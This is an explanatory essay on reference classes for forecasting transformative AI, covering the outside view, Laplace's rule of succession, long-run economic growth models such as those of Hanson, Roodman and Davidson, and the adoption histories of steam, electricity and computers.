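# Reference classes for transformative AI and what each one implies

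## What a reference class is and what the classes for AI are asked to predict

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster picks a set of past cases (the reference class), counts how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate), and starts from that frequency. No AI has yet transformed the world, so forecasters have drawn their classes from economic history, the spread of earlier inventions, the fate of animals that met humans, and the nuclear arms race. These classes lead to very different expectations about AI.

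An example from the 1970s shows how the method works. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. As he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters after about a year, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, what had happened to other teams at the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He ranked their own team slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished the book, which nobody ever used, eight years later.

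The team took the inside view when it estimated two years, reasoning from its own plan and its pace so far. Fox's answer came from the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the case and looking at the record of similar cases. The teams he remembered were the reference class, and 40% was the base rate of failure. Fox had known this all along and had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this as a general habit of treating the current problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past.

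Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not offer the eight years as proof of the method. Fox's survey also came from memory. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the particular case. *The outside view*, which follows a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman, gives the procedure. Planners choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their results, and decide where their own project falls in it. By 2005, the American Planning Association was encouraging planners to do this alongside their usual methods, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

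Even with good records, the estimate depends on the choice of class. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of a forecasting course, considers whether Joe Biden, 288 days into his term, would still be US president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or 84%. Leaving out the five presidents who had left office before day 288 raises the figure to 92%. Death rates for a 78-year-old man give 85%. These estimates are close, but the chapter also gives a bad example, a 2016 article that put Donald Trump in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president". By definition, no member of that class had ever won, and the article gave him a 3% chance. People disagree about who may choose the class for AI and by what rule.

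### Transformative AI, AGI and superhuman AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effect on the world, and he listed several ways AI could meet it. AI might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that drives such a transition. It might be able to do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons might reshape the world on that scale.

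Readers tended to underestimate how large a change the definition requires. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributed this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually means something far smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars. Instead of using the industrial revolution as a comparison, some forecasters set a numerical threshold, often a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

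Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, describes it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Sarma and colleagues set a lower bar, "most economically valuable work". Forecasts depend a good deal on the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

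Superhuman AI is clearly more capable than humans across most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" is a stronger version of the same idea. AI could be transformative without being general or superhuman. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, but is poor at much else.

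Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish software tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. By December 2026, leading models often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Software is only one part of what AGI in Davidson's sense would have to cover, and the world economy has not yet changed nearly as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

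### Arrival, impact and harm

A forecast about AI may concern when someone will build AI of a given power (the arrival question), how large and fast its effects will be (the impact question), or how likely it is to lead to catastrophe (the harm question). People often argue as if these were the same question. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when the economy will change.

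Forecasts of harm need particular care because many of them assume that superhuman AI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that it arrives this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of both is 5%. Another person's forecast of 10% may seem to conflict with that 5%, but the two people could agree if the 10% assumes arrival.

A class can provide plenty of evidence on one of these questions and none on the others. The history of electricity, for example, is direct evidence of how fast a powerful technology changes an economy, because historians can date when American factories adopted it and when their productivity rose, decades later. It is not evidence about extinction, because electric motors never threatened humanity's survival, and the lack of extinctions from technologies that never posed that risk is not evidence that a technology that might pose it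 is safe. Nor can it be used to predict when a technology will arrive, because the record starts once the technology exists.

The spread of humans among other species is evidence about what happens to a less capable party when a more capable one appears, but it can't be used to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. The history of long research programmes gives waiting times that can inform such an estimate, but it doesn't cover what happens after success.

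### Classes and analogies

The textbook teams and the presidential terms are reference classes in the full sense: each contained several cases, those cases closely resembled the one at hand, and someone could count the outcomes. Much of what people call an outside view of AI has none of these properties. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard people, including himself, call by that name. The list included reference class forecasting, extending a trend line, averaging several methods by feel, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. A well-known model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared on both this list and his matching list for the inside view.

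Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the phrase "outside view" involved a reference class. He complained that people extended the good reputation of the original method, which is supported by forecasting research, to habits that lack such support. He proposed that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

Kokotajlo also adopted a correction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes analogies from reference classes. An analogy can rest on one or two cases and a looser likeness. The distinction matters for a common argument that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo thinks the lack of past take-offs is instead a reason to consider the outside view weak, since it would be strong only if there were many to draw on.

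One critical reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse good words like "truth", and that asking speakers to be more specific would work without a ban. Kokotajlo called that version sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept the two terms to distinguish reasoning from patterns from reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that the label "outside view" had made the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with the coming of farming and then of industry seem stronger than it was. The reviewers have a point about the vocabulary, but Kokotajlo seems right on the substance. It is useful to ask how many members a proposed class has and whether anyone counted the outcomes.

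Several of the classes for AI do badly on that test. Farming and industry are only two transitions. The rise of humans is a single event, even though it affected many species. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) gathers classes for the harm question, calls them "reference classes or at least analogies", and grants that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented.

### Laplace's rule

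Plain counting also fails when the event has never happened, because it gives a base rate of zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast. The usual remedy is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession.

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Each trial can be represented by a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with a success whenever the number falls below *p*. Since *p* is drawn the same way, *n* trials involve *n* + 1 random numbers: the *n* draws and *p*. Neyman (2020) uses this setup to prove the rule in *An elegant proof of Laplace’s rule of succession*, and the case of no successes takes only a few lines.

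1. If no trial succeeds, every draw lies above *p*, which means that *p* is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers.
2. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of no success in *n* trials is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. In the same way, the chance of no success in *n* + *m* trials is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. Given that the first *n* trials have failed, the chance that the next *m* fail too is the second figure divided by the first:

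**chance of no success in the next *m* trials = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)**

For one more trial, this gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for another failure and 1/(*n* + 2) for a success. Under this rule, someone who was late to their first two meetings has a one in four chance of being on time for the third. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure before starting to count.

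*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the example of an invented region where instruments have recorded no earthquake in ten years. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of an earthquake next year is 1/12, or about 8%. The chance of another ten quiet years is 11/21, or about 52%, so the chance of at least one earthquake in that time is about 48%. Multiplying the chances of a quiet year for each of the ten years also gives 11/21, because everything in 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator.

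If the forecaster counts the quiet decade as one trial instead of ten, the chance of another quiet decade rises to 2/3 on the same evidence. This happens because the starting assumption gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long a trial lasts. A forecaster counting by decades therefore starts with a 1 in 2 chance of a quiet first decade, while one counting by years starts with a 1 in 11 chance. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by letting the length of a trial shrink towards zero. The chance of *t* more quiet years after *T* quiet years is then 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), which is one half here.

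That settles the units, but both formulas are still biased towards predicting success. Sevilla and Erdil warn that theirs does badly when the record is still short and there is reason to expect a long wait. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out that Laplace's rule would have given George Washington, the first US president, a 50% chance of resigning. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability.

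The two imaginary trials also show why an analogy to a single past case is weak evidence. If that case ended in disaster, the rule gives a 2/3 chance of disaster next time, and if it ended well, 1/3. Either estimate depends mostly on the assumption, since two of its three trials are imaginary. The imaginary trials matter much less for the 58 presidential terms, 49 of them completed, where the rule gives 50/60, or 83%, almost the same as the raw 84%.

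### The classes in use

The comparisons that forecasters apply to AI run from long statistical series to single episodes, and few of them bear on all three questions.

| Class | Record it draws on | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Past transitions to faster growth | Estimates of world output over the very long run | Arrival and impact |
| Steam, electricity and computers | Dates of adoption and later gains in productivity | Impact |
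| Trends in computing power and technical performance | Measurements repeated over years or decades | Arrival |
| Ambitious research goals | How long past goals took, and how many researchers never reached | Arrival |
| Heavily promoted technologies that fell short | Early promises set against later results | Arrival and impact |
| The arrival of a more capable species | What became of other species as humans spread | Harm |
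| Failed predictions of doom and feared inventions | Past warnings and what followed them | Harm |
| Nuclear weapons | The history of the weapons and of efforts to control them | Harm |
| Rising powers and great-power wars | Past shifts of power between states | Harm |

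## Long-run economic output: past transitions to faster growth

The world economy has moved to much faster growth at least twice, after people took up farming and again around the industrial revolution. Forecasters who treat those episodes as a reference class ask when another might come and how fast the economy would then grow. They then suggest AI as the most plausible cause.

### Hanson's growth modes

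Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a formal model to 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce in a year) spanning two million years. The figures here come from his May 2000 revision. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population figures because income per person stayed close to subsistence for most of history. For the remote past, Hanson instead used populations of about ten thousand in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

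A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson's simpler model adds together four exponential growth modes, each with its own doubling time. A fast mode can exist for centuries before it is large enough to show in the total. The sum differs from the data by 1.8% on average, while the best smoothly accelerating curve differs by 10% and gives infinite output in 2004. But one of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, is hard to interpret, and Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum cannot produce a transition as slow as the industrial revolution.

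He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining modes, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

**combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)**

*x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is the output of the new one, and *a* sets how sharp the transition is. When *a* is 1, the formula gives the sum of *x* and *y*. When *a* is very large, it gives whichever of the two is bigger, so growth switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* falls towards 0, the transition takes longer and longer.

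The growth rate of the combined output is an average of the growth rates of *x* and *y*, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. Suppose the new mode is a hundredth the size of the old. If *a* is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming, the new mode has less than 0.002% of the weight, which is too little to notice. If *a* is 0.094, his estimate for industry, it has 39%. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming in return.

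| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest from (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Largest from (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The CES version needs only three modes and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. Its oddest feature is that it dates industry to 2020. This implies that in 2000, when world output was doubling about every 15 years, the industrial transition was only partly complete and growth would keep accelerating.

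### The next doubling time

Hanson assumed that another transition would shorten the doubling time by about as much as the earlier ones had. Between hunting and farming it fell from 224,000 years to 909, which is 7.9 halvings. Between farming and industry it fell by 7.2 halvings. He took one more case from biology: the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years since the Cambrian explosion, and going from that pace to the hunters' pace took 7.3 halvings. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the next one would be:

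- 329 / 2^7.2 = 2.2 weeks
- 329 / 2^7.3 = 2.1 weeks
- 329 / 2^7.9 = 1.4 weeks

Hanson's unrounded figures give doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which makes it about 67 million times larger.

All three numbers start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, so their similarity doesn't make the forecast precise. That doubling time means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. World output took 19 years to double after 2000. The plain sum starts from the observed 15 years and includes the smaller steps into and out of the unexplained mode. It gives a next doubling time of 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson preferred the CES version, but the two fit the data about equally well.

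### The implied dates

To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson assumed that the world economy would double as many times during the industrial growth mode as it had during some earlier mode.

| Earlier mode that industry matches | Next transition (sum) | Next transition (CES) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the earlier economic modes | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| The growth of animal brains | 2162 | 2072 |

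Three of these dates had passed before he wrote. In the CES version, industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming did, even though it had not yet arrived by the model's definition. If we instead count the doublings of each mode's own output while that mode was the largest, the CES dates move to 2067 and 2075, or to 2120 for the comparison with brains.

Hanson also refitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for the next century with the actual 37-fold growth in world output. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated with the later data included. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth-rate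 estimates.

Hanson's forecast also changed as he revised the work. In a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he suggested a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. The May 2000 paper concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". The December 2000 version, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, changes these phrases to "could see" and "roughly two weeks or less". The December abstract is more tentative but gives a shorter doubling time, saying that the pattern "weakly suggests" one measured in days.

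Such a transition might come with very little warning. Hanson worked through a case with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition as gradual, relative to its own pace, as the industrial one. If the growth rate first rose noticeably in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had since two million BC. He thought people might see the new mode earlier if they looked at individual sectors of the economy. For example, the number of scientific journals had been doubling every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took a century to double. His candidate for the next such sector was computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades, and he cited predictions from the 1990s that computers would begin to replace most human labour around the mid-2020s.

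### Smooth acceleration

The same history can also be read without any separate modes. Michael Kremer, in a 1993 paper on population since one million BC, argued that growth had sped up continuously because more people have more ideas, and better technology in turn supports more people. In its simplest form the rule is:

**growth rate = s × y^B**

where *y* is the size of the economy (or the population) and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is steady and exponential. If *B* is above 0, growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total reaches infinity at a definite date. The time left is 1/(*B* × the current growth rate). Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population in 1960 and arrived, apparently tongue in cheek, at Friday 13 November 2026. Population has since fallen well below the curve: its growth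 rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Output has kept closer to the curve than population has. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the rule, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later output, and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated *B* at 0.55. In the fitted model, starting from 2019 output, the median year in which the economy reaches infinity is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories.

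Roodman does not defend the literal forecast of infinite output, which is obviously false. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he takes it as a sign that the system is unstable and that growth could be very large before something the model leaves out stops it. When he extended the model to include natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

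The 2047 date also assumes faster growth than has occurred. With *B* at 0.55, the formula above predicts infinite output 28 years after 2019 only if the economy is growing about 6.5% a year. Doubling in 19 years means growth of about 3.7% a year, which moves the date to roughly 2069, about 50 years after 2019. The median also changes with the data Roodman uses. The full million-year series gives 2060 or 2041, depending on how he spaces the observations after 1950. Population alone gives 2175, and De Long's output series, stopped at 2000, gives 2022.

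### Davidson on explosive growth

These curves give no reason why the acceleration should resume. Davidson gave one in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, in which he asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year, which he called explosive growth, by 2100.

His argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If a country doubles its workers and factories, it can run two copies of everything, and output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, each copy produces twice as much, and output quadruples. Roodman's account adds another step. If every input starts at 1 and rises to 2, output goes from 1 to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input then gains 4 instead of 1 and reaches 6, which raises output to 36, a ninefold increase after the initial fourfold one.

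The loop works only if extra output produces extra workers. For most of history it did, because more food meant more surviving children. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, and since about 1900 income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra workers. AI that can replace human workers would restore the link, since a firm could spend its profits on more AI systems, which could produce goods and do research.

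Davidson put the chance of such AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which together give a chance of more than 10%. An appendix gives his overall figure as about 30%. The arrival estimate is from 2021, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so a forecaster would probably give a higher one today. The economists in the largest survey Davidson found were far more sceptical. Every one of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. However, the survey had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not mentioned AI.

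Davidson dismissed some objections outright. One was that 30% annual growth is far outside anything on record. He replied that growth of 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900 had each been unprecedented too. He also did not think diminishing returns to research would rule out 30% growth. Ideas do get harder to find, but the models already account for that, and a research workforce that grows with output can more than offset it.

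Davidson gave more weight to three other problems. The first was that no large sector was growing at close to 30% a year. The economist William Nordhaus had also run seven tests on US data for signs of an approaching take-off. Five gave evidence against one, and a simple extrapolation of the other two put it at around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040. The second problem was that a few essential tasks that nobody can automate might hold back everything else. The third was that regulation, mining, transport or slow physical experiments might limit how fast the whole economy could grow. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, partly because whole countries have grown at 10% a year while catching up and managers already run businesses that grow at 30%. He said he had spent very little time on this question,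 although his forecast depends heavily on it.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most serious criticism of the historical case. Garfinkel reviewed the sources for premodern growth and found almost nothing that supports a long, smooth acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He agreed that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition would explain that rise at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

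His supporters and critics agree on much of this. One reply to the post accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are close to useless for measuring acceleration, because a population estimate for the year 1 that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 could change the answer. Roodman had tested for such errors by shifting all his estimates up or down together, with the largest shifts for the oldest ones, and the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring about errors in the same direction, but ancient estimates could easily be too high in one century and too low in the next.

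Hanson's data have similar problems. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in the source for Hanson's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC. The area and density given there multiply to about 9.65 million. Hanson's other early figure, for two million BC, comes from genetic evidence about the size of a breeding population, which can be much smaller than the total population.

Kremer has one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on ancient growth rates. He compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since the end of the last ice age. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as it should if more people produce more ideas. A perfect match among five regions has a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. It counts against this explanation that the industrial revolution began in Britain rather than in China or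 India, which were far more populous.

Records improve after 1500, but they do not settle whether industry was a separate mode. Commenters on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argued over British output, which grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then to the early 1900s. Even at 0.6%, output doubles in little more than a century, several times faster than in Hanson's farming mode, and this growth began long before the factories. One defender of distinct phases admitted that these numbers fit a smoother process better and that the picture was less clear than he had thought. But when Roodman fitted his smooth model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. A model of steady noise around a smooth trend should not underestimate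 output three times in a row. The industrial revolution was probably too gradual to be a simple switch between modes, but still faster than Roodman's curve can explain.

Growth has not kept accelerating since 1900, which is a problem for nearly every account. Both the smooth-acceleration model and Hanson's CES version, with its industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, imply that it should have. Davidson's explanation, falling birth rates, is the best available, though he arrived at it knowing what had happened. On his account, the older data can't date the next speed-up and only support the claim that growth accelerates when output can buy more labour. If Garfinkel is right about the data, they support even that claim only weakly, and the argument has to rest mostly on growth theory.

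Karnofsky replied that the conclusion holds whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through separate modes. The industrial period is much shorter than any earlier one and its growth much faster, and if it was a new mode, another new mode is possible. He conceded that separate modes would make the case somewhat weaker. His reply seems right, but two past transitions need not lead to a third, and "possible" is a much weaker claim than Hanson's "likely".

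A century of steady growth doesn't rule out an explosion either. A pattern that has held for 126 years has a 63% chance of holding for another 74, to 2100, under the version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on trial length. The remaining 37% covers a slowdown as well as an explosion. Davidson considered a slowdown highly plausible, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as populations stop growing.

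### Economic forecasts since 2023

Later work has not narrowed the range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published forecasts, using a historical trend of 2.07% growth a year as the baseline. The lowest forecast adds 0.12 percentage points to that trend. Another, in which labour and capital become perfect substitutes, rises gradually to 18% a year by 2045. The highest, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reaches 30% a year from 2028. By 2045 the world economy would be about 1.5 times its 2025 size on the lowest forecast and about 130 times on the highest.

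Much of the gap between low and high forecasts comes from the choice of past cases. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes existing estimates as generally conservative, because they draw on historical data that mostly count AI as part of information technology. It lists one by Filippucci and Schief (2024) of an extra 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of growth a year for ten years. A forecast based on computers will be about that size almost regardless of what AI can do. The high forecasts assume that AI replaces labour in general, which no past technology has done.

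Economists who take that assumption seriously give higher odds than Davidson does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed twelve arguments for and against explosive growth in 2023 and put the odds of it happening by the end of the century at even, with a great deal of uncertainty. It also describes a 2025 model that combines measured trends in AI with standard growth theory. World growth in that model can exceed 30% a year in 2045, using parameters taken from data, earlier studies and judgement. These results show that explosive growth follows from fairly ordinary economics once machines can do the work. They are much weaker evidence that machines will be able to do all of it, or that nothing else will limit growth.

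### Dates, size and harm

This class is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Hanson's dates run from 1963 to 2162, and Roodman's medians run from 2022 to 2175 depending on the series. Davidson took the chance of sufficiently capable AI from other evidence, including his separate report on AGI timing, and used economic history only to ask what would follow.

The class is much more informative about the size of any future transition. The smallest step in Hanson's tables, from the unexplained mode to industry, would cut a 15-year doubling time to about four years, or 19% growth a year. The main transitions each shortened the doubling time more than a hundredfold. Bad data matter less for estimating the size of a transition than for estimating the shape of the curve. If the true doubling time under farming was half or twice Hanson's estimate, the predicted next doubling time changes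 by a factor of two, so a forecast of two weeks becomes a week or a month. A forecaster who expects a transition comparable to the earlier ones should therefore expect a far larger increase in growth than a good decade for productivity brings, although physical limits could stop it early and two cases are too few to determine its exact size.

The record of past growth provides no evidence about harm. World product measures how much the world economy produces, and it can rise regardless of who controls production or who benefits. Humanity survived both earlier transitions, but people supplied the labour and ideas each time, and the growth Davidson describes would no longer need human labour or ideas.

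## Adoption records of steam, electricity and computers

Most economists treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and raises growth for a while, which is a smaller change than the coming of farming or industry. This reference class has few members, but their records are far better than those for ancient economic output, and they suggest a slow and moderate effect.

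*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) sets out three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Many industries use it (pervasiveness), it has a lot of room to improve, and its improvements make research in the industries that use it more productive ("innovational complementarities"). The electric motor met the third criterion because cheap motors prompted engineers to design new kinds of factory.

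These criteria are loose. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, noted that other scholars' lists included the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, and doubted that history was long enough for so many revolutions. The class also has a selection bias, because historians usually list a technology after seeing its effects. It can therefore be used to study how major technologies spread, but not to estimate how often a promising one becomes major.

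### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), Britain still had more than three times as much water power as steam power in 1800, and steam drew level only in 1830. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, once boilers could safely hold higher pressure. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

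Crafts estimated that steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, and 0.38 at the peak, between 1850 and 1870. Steam therefore contributed almost nothing to growth during most of the industrial revolution. Crafts put the delay before steam had a large effect on growth at about 80 years, counting from Watt's engine. The delay would be nearly 140 years if counted from Thomas Newcomen's cruder engine of 1712.

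Electricity took about half as long. Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after about 30 years of growth below 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

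The delay came mostly from the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. A factory could then be a lightly built single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without halting the rest. But the old plants still worked, and replacing them was seldom profitable until the 1920s.

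Two other changes helped. Electricity from central stations became much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe pushed real factory wages 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which changed how firms hired and kept workers. David and Wright think the new technology and the new labour market together caused the surge, so electricity explains only part of it.

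For computers, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the start of the era to 1971, when the first commercial microprocessor went on sale. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, thought the expectations behind this remark were unrealistic. By his estimate, information technology added 0.69 percentage points a year to US growth between 1974 and 1990, already more than steam ever had, and 1.86 points between 1996 and 2000.

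| Technology | Start | Wide use | Clear productivity gain | Peak yearly contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1769 | 1830, level with water power | About 1850, after 80 years | 0.38 points, 1850–70 |
| Electricity (US) | 1881 | 1919, half of factory power | 1920s, after 40 years | 0.98 points, 1919–29 |
| Computers (US) | 1971 | 1997, half of workers use one | About 1995, after 25 years | 1.86 points, 1996–2000 |

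The peaks aren't strictly comparable. The steam figure is for output per worker, and the other two are for total output. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody did for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment raised the computer figure by up to 0.2 points a year before 1995. He also inferred, from a comparison across industries, that factory redesign contributed about 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points. His figure for computers includes no such indirect gains.

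The delays seem to be getting shorter. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. If AI's delay were again a little over half the previous one, it would be about 12 to 15 years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the clear productivity gain would come in the mid-2030s. Three delays are a weak basis for this forecast, especially since each depends on a debatable starting date.

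### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may appear to fall while a general-purpose technology is spreading. The economist Chad Syverson explains why in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. To get much out of AI, a firm has to retrain people and redesign its work. That effort is an investment, but standard accounts record only its cost.

Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganise the work around AI. Output and measured productivity both fall by 10%, even though the ten have built something valuable. If they had spent the year putting up an office block, the accounts would have counted it as output. Later the ten return to production, and the firm makes 20% more than it did before the reorganisation. The statistics now overstate the productivity gain, because they don't count the better organisation as an input, although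 it is a form of capital that the firm paid for. Measured productivity therefore dips below the true figure and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for earlier technologies the dip could last well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%. The idea is plausible and fits the history of electricity, but it makes early data hard to interpret, because both a great technology in its investment phase and a disappointing one can be expected to produce weak productivity growth in the first ten years.

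### From past technologies to a number for AI

The simplest forecast assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reports that growth in European labour productivity rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–32, during electrification. In the US it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as digital technology spread. A similar acceleration from AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for about a decade. This estimate attributes the whole acceleration to the technology, which is generous given David and Wright's findings on wages.

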